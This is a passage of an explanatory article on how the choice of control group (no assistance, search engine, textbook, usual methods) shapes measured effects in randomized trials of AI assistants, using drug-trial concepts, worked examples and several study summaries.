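# Search-engine and no-assistance control groups in evaluations of AI assistants

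## Control groups in studies of AI assistance

Studies of AI assistance measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do, such as how many problems they solve or how well they write. Most now concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers compare people who have the AI with a control group that does the same task without it. Some studies allow the control group no assistance, while others let it search the web, read a textbook or work as usual. This choice affects the size of the measured effect and sometimes its direction.

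In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid 354 people in the United States to work through 15 fraction problems online. Slightly more than half had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had loaded the panel with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group worked alone and was told not to use AI tools or Google. The chatbot group solved more of those 12 problems and skipped fewer. Then the panel disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

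Both results compare a chatbot with no assistance. A search engine might have come close to the chatbot on the first 12 problems, since common search engines work out arithmetic typed into the search box, though participants would still have had to convert decimals into the fractions the experiment required. On the last three problems, someone who had looked up 12 answers on Google might have missed the same practice as someone who had asked GPT-5 for them. The experiment didn't test either possibility, because participants were not allowed to search. A study of how AI help affects unaided skill doesn't need a search group, but without one its results are not evidence of how chatbots compare with the tools people had before.

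### Random assignment and the control group

The fraction experiment was a randomized controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to groups called arms. People in the treatment arm get what is being tested, in this case the chatbot. The control condition is whatever people in the control arm may use instead.

Studies of AI assistance need control groups for the same reason clinical trials do. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), states that control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from outcomes with other causes. In a study of AI assistance, people's scores can also change because they get practice, get tired, or face harder problems. Researchers can't observe the same person attempting the same problem for the first time both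 with and without help, so they use the control group to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they call the counterfactual.

Random assignment makes the control group a fair comparison. If people chose their own group, those who find fractions hard might be more likely to choose the chatbot, and a later gap between the groups would partly reflect that difference. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly, including those that researchers didn't think to measure.

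This protection can fail after assignment, as it did in the fraction experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could meet the second requirement by copying the chatbot's answers, but only if they were in the treatment arm. The filters removed 6 of 191 people from the treatment arm and 43 of 163 from the control arm, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with. The researchers noted this problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, screening them on three easy problems that everyone attempted alone beforehand. The arms then lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. The gap on the final problems remained but was much smaller, 71% against 77%.

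The second experiment also changed what the controls saw. In the first, only the chatbot arm had a panel on the screen, so only that arm had one taken away. In the second, the controls also had a panel, which was removed at the same point. It showed worked solutions to the practice problems they had just done, and so contained nothing new to them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials of this kind, also recommends giving the controls a placeholder interface and keeping everything identical except access to AI.

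Studies of AI assistants have no equivalent of the placebo, which drug trials can use to keep patients from knowing who is getting the drug. Controls who know they are missing out on the AI may become discouraged, which inflates its apparent benefit, or they may work harder to show they can do without it, which shrinks it. Liu and colleagues told their controls that they were in the "self-learning condition" of a study on ways of learning, which at least avoided presenting them as the group that went without AI.

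### What each tool gives the user

Tools differ in the information they hold and also in how much work they leave to the person.

A search engine returns a ranked list of links. The user has to choose search terms, decide which pages to open and trust, and assemble an answer from them. An LLM chatbot writes one answer to the question as the user worded it, can tailor that answer to the user's case, and takes follow-up questions. It can also state an error fluently or give no source to check. *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making* describes a trial in occupational medicine in which participants noticed some of these differences. Those with ChatGPT liked the follow-up questions and the reasons it gave, but disliked the missing references and the wait for a full reply. Those who searched the internet called the work laborious and left no positive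 comments.

Search engines and chatbots now overlap. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and search engines often show an LLM-written summary above the links, such as Google's AI Overviews. Someone who types a question into Google may therefore read a chatbot-like answer without having asked for one. Researchers who want people to search without AI have to remove these summaries first.

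A question-and-answer forum, such as Stack Overflow for programmers, holds answers that people wrote to earlier questions, often with comments and votes. A user can read these answers or post a new question and wait for a reply. The distinction matters in an experiment because a participant who posts a question is asking other people for help.

### The control conditions in use

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The experts said that control groups vary widely, with some given basic internet search and others given human experts or other software. Six control conditions recur in the literature.

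- *No assistance.* Participants do the task with no outside source of information, as in the first fraction experiment. The control group in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) similarly wrote essays with no help from an LLM, while a second group could send a chatbot three prompts and a third could send as many as it liked.
- *Textbook or documentation.* Participants get a fixed body of reference material. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) one group had an electronic textbook, alongside groups with Google, with ChatGPT and with no help.
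- *Search engine.* Participants may search the web but may not use an LLM. This is a search control, and studies of misuse risk often call it "internet-only". The researchers behind *Search or Chat?* (2026) randomly gave people either a search engine or a chatbot to look into a disputed question, such as whether to ban bottled water.
- *Search plus forums.* In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory study lasting eight weeks, controls could search the web and read forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but could not post, comment or vote.
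- *Usual methods.* Participants use whatever they would normally use for the task. For *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Lagos in 2024, doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with their ordinary guidelines, textbooks and websites, LLMs excepted. (This was an observational study, without random assignment.)
- *An older AI or other software.* The control arm has an earlier tool for the same job. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared people who had ChatGPT with people who had a symptom-assessment app, a program that asks about symptoms and suggests how urgently to seek care.

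Studies do not always fit these categories, and their labels can mislead. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) labels its control group "No AI", but that group could use Google with the AI features switched off, while the ChatGPT group had no search engine. Readers who see "AI" and "No AI" side by side on a chart will probably assume that the experiment compared a chatbot with no assistance, rather than with a search engine. The control group was not required to search, however, so a student who chose not to was working unaided.

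The treatment arm needs the same scrutiny, because the biology and programming studies both had search controls but measured different effects. In the biology study, the people with LLMs also had the internet, so the trial measured the effect of adding a chatbot to search. The programming study tested replacing search with a chatbot.

A documentation control can isolate the chatbot's effect better than a search-engine or no-assistance control. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), all participants wrote an essay from the same set of documents. Some also had a chatbot with no internet connection that drew only on those documents. Both groups therefore had the same information, and they differed in whether an LLM could find and digest it for them. The drawback is that few people outside a laboratory use a chatbot confined to a handful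 of documents.

The study *Althea* (2026), named after an AI system that helps people check news claims, had two conditions without AI. Participants in one had no claim to verify, while those in the other verified the claim themselves, searching and comparing sources step by step. The researchers used both because they thought any request to evaluate a claim prompts some reflection, so there is no true "no-intervention" condition.

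A "usual methods" control condition also has a weakness, because habits change. Banning LLMs took little away from a nurse who had never used one, but a nurse who consults a chatbot every day loses part of their usual method, so the condition no longer represents usual practice.

For drug trials, the FDA distinguishes controls who get no treatment from controls who get a different active treatment, and notes that a single trial can include more than one kind. Using both kinds is also useful in chatbot studies, because if people with a chatbot and people with a search engine score the same, both tools may have helped or neither may have. Comparing their scores with those of a group that had no assistance can show which is the case.

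### Baselines and uplift

Paskov and colleagues reserve "control condition" for the comparison group inside a study, which lets researchers identify what the AI caused. A baseline is the reference point for judging an effect, and it may come from another study or another year. People often use "control" and "baseline" interchangeably, which does little harm in a simple experiment, but the distinction matters when they apply a result outside the study that produced it.

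Suppose a company runs a trial in 2026 comparing people who use its new chatbot with people who have the internet but no LLMs, and finds that the chatbot helps a lot. A regulator wants to know what the new model adds to the free chatbots that the public already had in 2025. Even a flawless trial may not answer this question, because the regulator's baseline includes those chatbots and the control group did not have them.

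"Baseline" also has a third use. In medicine it usually means the patient's state before treatment begins, and many AI studies use it in that sense for scores on a first test. Such scores cannot replace a control arm. In the second fraction experiment, the three practice problems showed how well people did at the start, but only the control arm could show how they would have done 15 minutes later without the chatbot.

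"Uplift" is the usual name for the change that access to AI causes in what people can do, relative to a stated control condition. Organizations have used the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents that the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks, the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one model version and the next, with no human performance involved. The guidelines avoid the term as a label because it presupposes improvement. Paskov and colleagues keep it but concede that it is a misnomer, since some studies find no gain. The objection is fair, but the word is too well established to drop, and it does little harm as long as uplift is defined so that it can be zero or negative.

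An uplift figure is hard to interpret if the comparison is left out. If people score 40 on a task unaided, 60 with a search engine and 65 with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 25 points over no assistance and 5 points over the search engine. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a measured effect is "always relative to something".

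*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template in which a claim names the people, the AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the second fraction experiment, the claim would read roughly as follows: among online participants in the United States who could solve at least one easy fraction problem, access to GPT-5 for 11 problems lowered the share of correct answers on three later, unaided problems by about 6 percentage points (0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.36), compared with doing the same problems without AI, a calculator or Google, in one session of about 15 minutes. Because the claim states the comparison, readers can see that the experiment did not test search engines.

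## What each comparison estimates

An invented example shows how far a chatbot's measured effect can vary with the control condition. Suppose researchers give a large group of people a task that each person either completes or fails. They randomly assign everyone to one of four arms: no assistance, a search engine with no AI features, a chatbot that cannot search the web, or both tools together. The success rates come out like this:

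| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 20% (N) | 50% (S) |
| **AI** | 55% (A) | 60% (B) |

Each figure estimates the share of the whole group that would succeed if everyone were in that arm. The figures describe access rather than use, so someone in the AI arm who never opens the chatbot still counts towards that arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this "intention-to-treat" approach for the main analysis and, as a check, a separate estimate for the people who complied with their assignment.

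Three differences between these averages correspond to the main questions that researchers have about AI assistance.

- The *total effect* is performance with AI minus performance with no assistance, or A − N. In the example it is 55 − 20 = 35 percentage points.
- The *replacement effect* is performance with AI alone minus performance with search alone, or A − S. Here it is 5 points.
- The *add-on effect* is performance with AI and search together minus performance with search alone, or B − S. Here it is 10 points.

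The total and replacement effects differ by exactly the amount that search helps:

total effect = replacement effect + (search − nothing)

A − N = (A − S) + (S − N)

35 = 5 + 30

The identity holds for any success rates as long as all three averages describe the same people doing the same task, because S cancels out. In the example, people could have gained 30 of the chatbot's 35 points by using a search engine instead. If the answer were not on the web, S would equal N, and the total and replacement effects would be the same.

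The total effect matters to someone who would otherwise have no assistance, such as a traveller with a chatbot installed on a laptop but no internet connection. The replacement effect matters to a school deciding whether pupils should look things up with Google or with a chatbot. The add-on effect applies to people who gain a chatbot and can still use the rest of the internet, like the treatment arm in the eight-week biology study.

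If the chatbot were worse, so that people using it alone succeeded only 40% of the time, and the other three figures stayed the same, it would still beat no assistance by 20 points but would lose to search by 10. The add-on effect would still be 10 points, because it does not depend on A. This could happen if people accept the chatbot's errors when they can't check them but catch those errors when they can search. Someone could accurately cite this one experiment to promote the chatbot, to warn against it, or to recommend using it alongside Google.

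None of these averages shows how many people a tool helps. In the original example, the replacement effect of 5 points could mean that 5% of people succeed only with the chatbot and nobody succeeds only with search. It could also mean that 50% succeed only with the chatbot and 45% only with search, so giving everyone the same tool would make at least 45% of people fail when they would have succeeded with the other. Comparing randomized arms can't distinguish these cases, because each person is in only one arm.

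### Ratios and overlap

Researchers sometimes report ratios instead of differences. The chatbot multiplies the success rate by 2.75 compared with no assistance (55/20) and by 1.1 compared with search (55/50). Adding the chatbot to search multiplies the rate by 1.2 (60/50). The identity then becomes a multiplication, 2.75 = 1.1 × 2.5, where 2.5 is the success rate with search divided by the rate with no assistance (50/20).

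A ratio doesn't show the starting rate. The chatbot raises success from 20% to 55%, a ratio of 2.75. A tool that raises success from 2% to 5.5% has the same ratio, although it helps only 3.5 more people in every hundred. Ratios also change when researchers count failures instead of successes. The chatbot cuts the failure rate by a little less than half, from 80% to 45%. Reporting the success rate in each arm avoids these problems, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

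The chatbot adds 35 points for people with no other tool but only 10 for people who already have search. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the interaction, which here is 10 − 35 = −25 points. If the effects simply added up, people with both tools would gain 30 points from search and 35 from the chatbot, for a success rate of 85%. Their actual rate is only 60%, because each tool supplies much of the help that the other would have given. Search likewise adds 30 points for people with no other tool but only 5 for people who already have the chatbot.

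A negative interaction can have other causes. People with two tools may lose time switching between them. On an easy task, a negative interaction can be unavoidable because success rates can't exceed 100%. If people succeed 60% of the time unaided, 80% with search and 90% with a chatbot, adding both gains to the unaided rate would give 110%.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) gives a fictitious trial in which treatment A lowers the rate of a bad outcome from 50% to 33.3% among patients who don't get treatment B, and from 9.1% to 4.8% among those who do. The drops are about 17 and 4 percentage points, which is a large interaction on that scale. But A halves the odds of the outcome in both groups, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. A claim that a chatbot "adds less" for people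 who can search therefore needs to specify the scale.

### Factorial trials

The four-arm experiment is a 2 × 2 factorial trial, in which participants get one treatment, the other, both or neither. It is the only design discussed here that estimates the total, replacement and add-on effects and the interaction between the treatments.

Many factorial trials are run for a different reason, which is to test two treatments with the number of participants needed to test one. To estimate the effect of treatment A, researchers compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, ignoring who also got B. If the arms in the example are equal in size, the average is 57.5% with AI and 35% without. The difference of 22.5 points is halfway between the total effect of 35 and the add-on effect of 10. It is the correct estimate for a population in which half the people, chosen at random, can use a search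 engine.

The shortcut is safe only if the treatments don't interact, which is a poor assumption for a chatbot and a search engine. Kahan and colleagues illustrate the danger with MIST2, a trial of two drugs, DNase and tPA, for infection in the lining of the lungs. The combined comparison suggested that DNase multiplied the odds of referral for surgery by 2.44. The figure was 3.46 among patients who did not get tPA and 0.65 among those who did, which would mean that DNase lowered those odds when given with tPA. The last estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 4.09. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the effect changes direction, but it does show that a single figure for "the effect of DNase" could mislead a doctor whose patients were already taking tPA.

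Kahan and colleagues conclude that researchers have to define the effect of one treatment in terms of the other. They list the effect of A without B, the effect of A with B, the effect of A when people use B as they usually would, and the effect of A and B together compared with neither. If A is the chatbot and B is search, the first two are the total and add-on effects, and the last is 60 − 20 = 40 points. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* likewise calls for researchers to state whether each reported effect is with or without the other treatment. Kahan and colleagues' list, which they do not present as complete, does not include the replacement effect. That effect differs in kind because the person gains a chatbot and loses a search engine at the same time.

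Their third effect corresponds to a usual-methods control. Suppose that 60% of people would normally search for help and 40% would just attempt the task. Weighting the add-on and total effects by those shares gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 = 20 points. This calculation assumes that people search equally often with or without a chatbot, and that people who choose to search would benefit from each tool as much as people assigned to it. The first assumption is doubtful here. If everyone who got the chatbot stopped searching, 55% of them would succeed, compared with 38% of a control group using its usual methods, and the effect would be 17 points. When usual practice is the main interest, Kahan and colleagues recommend a simpler two-arm trial that lets both groups use the other treatment as they normally would.

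### How many people each comparison needs

The three effects also differ greatly in what they cost to measure. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm. The significance level determines z₁. It is conventionally 5% in a two-sided test, so the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The power determines z₂. It is the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, and is conventionally 80%. These conventions give z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

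For the total effect, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2475) / 0.35² = 26.1, so the trial needs about 27 people per arm. Detecting the add-on effect takes 385 per arm, and detecting the replacement effect takes about 1,560. The replacement effect is a seventh the size of the total effect, and the formula divides by the square of the difference, so the smaller size alone multiplies the required sample by 49. The rest of the increase arises because outcomes vary most when success rates are near 50%.

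Drug trials have the same problem. The FDA notes that placebo-controlled trials need fewer patients than any other design with a control group in the same trial. It also notes that trials that compare a drug with another active drug need many more, because the expected difference between the groups is smaller.

Many studies of AI assistance are too small to measure a modest replacement effect. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, the median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A trial that splits 110 people into two arms is just large enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75%. If the replacement effect were 5 points, as in the example, that trial would reach statistical significance about 8% of the time. If the observed effect were exactly 5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −14 to +24 points, so the chatbot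 could be much worse than search or much better.

Stricter significance levels require even larger samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives can set bad precedents in a young field. At that level the example needs about 45 people per arm for the total effect, 653 for the add-on effect and 2,650 for the replacement effect. According to the same guidelines, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect, a rule that applies when the two are equally large. At the conventional 5% level, detecting the 25-point interaction in the example takes about 113 people in each of the four arms, but a 10-point interaction would take around 700 per arm.

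Given these numbers, researchers on a small budget have a reason to choose a no-assistance control, even when their question is about search. A search control with too few people is a poor alternative because the most likely result is "no significant difference", which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the tools are equally good.

### Placebo, active-control and add-on trials

Drug researchers have faced a similar choice of comparisons for decades. The FDA's internationally harmonized E10 guidance distinguishes trials by what the control patients receive. In a placebo-controlled trial, they get a dummy treatment, and the difference between the groups measures the drug's total pharmacological effect. In an active-control trial, they get another drug already supported by evidence, so the difference measures only how the two drugs compare. In an add-on trial, everyone gets standard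 treatment, and researchers randomly add either the new drug or a placebo.

These designs correspond to the total, replacement and add-on effects, though the match is imperfect. A no-assistance control is closer to what the FDA calls a no-treatment control, because participants know which arm they are in. The FDA considers that design suitable mainly when outcomes are objective, and recommends evaluators who don't know who got what. An answer to a fraction problem is objective enough. The quality of an essay is less so, and graders should not know which essays had a chatbot's help. (The FDA also uses the term "replacement study", but for something else: patients on standard treatment also receive the new drug or a placebo, and doctors then withdraw the standard treatment to see who stays well.)

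Doctors often run add-on trials because they cannot ethically withhold a treatment that prevents death or permanent harm, as with drugs for cancer, epilepsy and heart failure. Few AI studies face that constraint, but the FDA's advice on when such trials succeed also applies to them. The standard treatment must leave room for improvement, and the two drugs should usually work by different mechanisms. Two drugs that work the same way have overlapping effects, as the chatbot and search engine do in the example. A chatbot that repeats the first page of Google results will add little for people who can search. It will probably add more when it does something search can't, such as finding the mistake in a person's own calculation.

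An active control also has to be fair. The FDA warns against comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one, and against outcomes whose timing favours one of the drugs. For example, a test of painkillers that gives heavy weight to the first few minutes will favour the faster drug. A time limit can similarly favour a chatbot over search. Five minutes may be enough to read a chatbot's reply but not to open and compare several web pages. If the chatbot group then did better, that would be good evidence that the chatbot helps people, but not that it is better than search as they ordinarily use it.

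A chatbot that outperforms search isn't necessarily better than no assistance, because misleading pages may leave searchers worse off than they would have been unaided.

### When the chatbot and search tie

If people succeed 50% of the time with either a chatbot or a search engine, a trial with only those two groups can't show whether both tools raised the rate from 20% or neither raised it.

The FDA calls the missing property assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A real difference between a trial's arms demonstrates assay sensitivity, but if the arms tie, researchers have to argue for it from outside evidence. They need to show that the control treatment reliably worked in earlier trials of similar design and that nothing about the new trial prevented it from working again.

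It can be risky to assume that an established treatment worked in a particular trial. The FDA notes that drugs for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, among other conditions, often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, although many other trials have clearly shown that they work. Similarly, search engines help people answer many factual questions, but they won't raise scores on a task that everyone can already do or that nobody can do in the time allowed.

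Carelessly run studies can understate the difference between groups. Patients who skip their pills shrink the measured difference between two drugs, and controls who secretly use a chatbot shrink the measured effect of an AI assistant. Researchers who hope to show that two treatments are equally good have less reason to prevent this than those who hope to find a difference, because some errors push the results towards equality.

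Drug researchers who want to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one run a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin in advance and try to rule out that the new treatment is worse by that much or more. Under the FDA's rule, the margin can't exceed the smallest benefit that the old treatment reliably has over a placebo. If earlier work showed that search adds at least 30 points on a certain kind of task, then a chatbot shown to be less than 10 points behind search must add more than 20. With a margin of 40 points, a useless chatbot could pass. This reasoning fails if search did not have its usual benefit in the new trial, which is again the problem of assay sensitivity.

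Adding a third arm with no assistance lets researchers test within the trial whether both tools help. This arm can be small because differences from no assistance are usually larger than differences between tools, and the FDA allows a placebo arm to be smaller than the active arms. In the invented example, a replacement trial needs about 1,560 people in each of its two arms. Adding 30 people with no assistance would increase the total by about 1% and would be enough to show that both tools help. The estimate of the benefit would be imprecise, with an uncertainty of about 15 points in either direction around search's 30-point advantage.

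If all three arms score about the same in a trial large enough to detect a useful difference, neither tool improved scores. The tools may not help with this kind of problem, or the test may be unable to register improvement. Researchers could find out which by giving a few participants help that is certain to work, such as a worked solution. If those participants don't score higher either, the test is at fault.

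### Comparing results across studies

Few studies have all four arms, so readers may try to estimate a missing comparison by combining separate studies. If one study finds that a chatbot raises scores by 35 points over no assistance, and another finds that search raises them by 30, subtracting gives a replacement effect of 5 points. Medical researchers call this an indirect comparison and have developed network meta-analysis to combine many such results.

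The subtraction is valid only if the two studies are alike in everything that influences the size of the effects. Suppose the chatbot study recruited novices, who went from 20% to 55%, while the search study recruited experienced people, who went from 60% to 75%. Subtracting 15 from 35 gives the chatbot an apparent 20-point advantage over search. If the novices would have reached 50% with a search engine, the true replacement effect for them is 5 points, and the other 15 come from comparing different people. Differences in task difficulty or the time allowed could distort the result in the same way, and random assignment within each study doesn't prevent this.

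This requirement of similarity is called transitivity, and Cochrane, an organization that produces reviews of medical evidence, treats it as the core assumption behind an indirect comparison. *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?* explains that the indirect result is biased if effect modifiers are unevenly distributed between the types of comparison. Effect modifiers are characteristics, such as experience, that change how much a treatment helps. Reviewers can sometimes check the indirect result against trials that compared the two treatments directly. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) calls disagreement between direct and indirect evidence "incoherence". But according to *Twenty years of network meta analysis* (Ades, 2024), transitivity is hard to verify, and even departures from it are difficult to detect in practice.

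Subtracting one effect from another can mislead even when the people and tasks are identical. In the example, the total effect minus the add-on effect is 35 − 10 = 25 points. This is the overlap between the tools, not the benefit of search, which is 30 points. Nor can anyone calculate the replacement effect from a study of the total effect and a study of the add-on effect, because the first compares A with N, the second compares B with S, and they have no arm in common.

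Pooling has similar problems. The average of 35, 5 and 10 is about 17 points, which doesn't match any choice people face and would rise if more researchers used no-assistance controls. Research on psychological treatment shows how much this can matter. *Is computerised CBT really helpful for adult depression?*, a meta-analysis of therapy delivered by computer, found that it reduced symptoms by 0.63 standard deviations compared with a waiting list, but by only 0.23 compared with usual treatment. In *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems*, the effect was 0.77 against no treatment and 0.21 against another active treatment, so the pooled figure of 0.50 is a poor guide to either comparison.

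The choice of control may not explain all of these gaps, because the trials may also have differed in their patients and therapies. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) describes considerable evidence that waiting-list controls inflate the apparent benefit of therapy, but says the exact causes are unclear. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* compared 4,281 ways of selecting and combining the evidence and also found larger effects against waiting lists than against usual care. It cautions against lumping different control conditions together.

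Studies of AI assistance would be easier to combine if more shared a control condition. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed standard sets of control tools for common settings such as academic research and professional services. If two laboratories tested different chatbots against the same search engine, with the same settings and time limit, their results would have a common reference point. The two studies would still need similar participants and tasks for the difference between their results to be meaningful.

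## Studies with no help, search and AI side by side

Only a few experiments have given the same task to people with no assistance, people with a search engine and people with AI. They are useful because a reader can compare the AI group with either control group while the task and the type of participant stay the same.

Searching the web, from choosing a query to combining the findings, takes prior knowledge and patience. People need to know enough about a subject to pick good search terms and recognize a relevant result, according to earlier research summarized in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, and students often type long, conversational questions that search engines have handled poorly. In the *Althea* study, eight people were asked to check news claims with ordinary web tools, and many gave up within five minutes. One complained of "too much information with no clear path forward".

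A chatbot does most of this work, but the person still has to judge whether the answer is right. They often have less evidence for that judgment, because they may never see a page that contradicts the answer.

If people with a chatbot outperform people with no assistance, several differences between the groups could have affected the result. The chatbot users had information that the controls lacked, spent part of their time consulting a tool, and repeatedly interrupted the task to do so. With a search control, both groups have a source of information, spend time looking things up and interrupt the task. The main remaining difference is whether the person or the chatbot chooses, reads and combines the sources.

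The match is only rough, because the web and a chatbot don't hold the same information and searching may take longer.

### What searching does on its own

Searching has effects of its own, which can be small or harmful, so a search control is not a neutral baseline, though it is sometimes treated as one.

*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) tested 5,000 adults in the United States in April 2019, before ChatGPT or AI summaries existed. Each participant read one of 48 short descriptions of a health problem, listed the three most likely diagnoses and decided how urgently the patient needed care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again. The share whose list included the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. The share who judged the urgency correctly barely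 changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%. Working without the internet, 21 primary care doctors diagnosed 96% of the cases correctly, so the cases were not especially obscure.

The small gain in diagnosis was the net result of changes in both directions. About 19% of the people who started with a wrong diagnosis found the right one, while about 11% of those who started with the right one abandoned it. Overall, 85% of people kept their original diagnosis.

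Levine and Mehrotra had no group that answered twice without searching, so part of the 4.2-point gain may have come from reconsidering the answer. The design could also understate the benefit of search, because participants searched only after committing to a diagnosis and may have been reluctant to drop it.

Searching can also make people more likely to believe false information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged popular news articles. In the first, 3,006 people in the United States rated articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to establish which were true. Encouraging people to search raised the share who rated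 a false or misleading article as true from roughly 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

In three more experiments, people rated an article, searched online, and rated it again. Belief in false articles rose by 6.6 to 7.1 points, even when people searched three to six months after publication, after fact-checkers had had time to respond. In the fifth experiment, the researchers required one group to use Google and recorded their search results with a browser plug-in. The increase was 10.7 points.

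The recordings suggest why. Searches about false articles were more likely to return links to unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% for other queries. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. For a false article that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of queries with that phrase returned an unreliable source, while queries with "famine" alone returned none. Aslett and colleagues didn't randomize the quality of the search results, so they can't be sure that bad results caused the false beliefs. But people who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

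Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. It therefore made people more inclined to believe an article whether or not it was true. Whether search looks helpful or harmful in a test would then depend on the mix of true and false articles.

By contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. Search results may have been better for those videos than for the articles in Aslett and colleagues' study, or the participants may have searched more skilfully.

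These findings affect how to read comparisons between chatbots and search. A chatbot that had no effect on users would look 10.7 points better than Google in the fifth experiment, which measured belief in false articles, and 4.2 points worse than search on the diagnosis task.

### When search accounts for most of the gain

*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* has the most complete set of controls. The researchers randomly assigned information systems students to work with no tools, an electronic textbook, Google or ChatGPT, and analysed results for 123 of them. The students studied data privacy, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For each of three tasks, they attended a 50-minute lecture, did exercises in a 100-minute lab session with their assigned tool, and then took a quiz without it. They explained the law in the first task, advised a company in the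 second, and evaluated a privacy notice and suggested improvements in the third. Three weeks after the last task, they took another unaided test.

The table gives the average scores out of 100 and the differences between ChatGPT and two of the controls.

| | No tools | E-textbook | Google | ChatGPT | ChatGPT minus no tools | ChatGPT minus Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, same day | 60.2 | 66.0 | 79.1 | 82.6 | +22.4 | +3.5 |
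| Explain, later test | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Advise, same day | 47.7 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 67.9 | +20.2 | +1.3 |
| Advise, later test | 45.9 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 | +18.6 | +1.4 |
| Evaluate, same day | 46.0 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 | −4.8 | −0.3 |
| Evaluate, later test | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 | −4.3 | −0.7 |

The Google group shows that an ordinary search engine provided most of the improvement seen with ChatGPT. Compared only with the no-tools group, ChatGPT would have appeared to greatly improve students' grasp of the law, but it was never more than 3.5 points ahead of Google. The groups were small, with 38 students using ChatGPT and 29 using Google. The 95% confidence interval for that 3.5-point lead runs from about −5 to +12, so the results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either tool.

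The ChatGPT group scored 16.6 points higher than the textbook group on the first quiz but 2.1 points lower on the later test. The researchers conclude that the early advantage of ChatGPT and Google diminished. That fits the first task but not the second, where all three groups with a source of information still led the no-tools group by 15 to 19 points on the later test.

On the third task the no-tools group had the highest averages, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The tools may have made so little difference partly because the instructions listed 14 of the regulation's requirements, which gave students with no tools much of the information that the others could look up. On the first task, students had to supply the requirements themselves. If this explanation is right, the tools helped on the earlier tasks by giving students access to information, and it mattered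 less whether a chatbot or a search engine provided it.

All students did the tasks in the same order, so each task may have affected the next. The researchers also excluded five students who broke the rules about tools and 24 who didn't finish.

### When search does not close the gap

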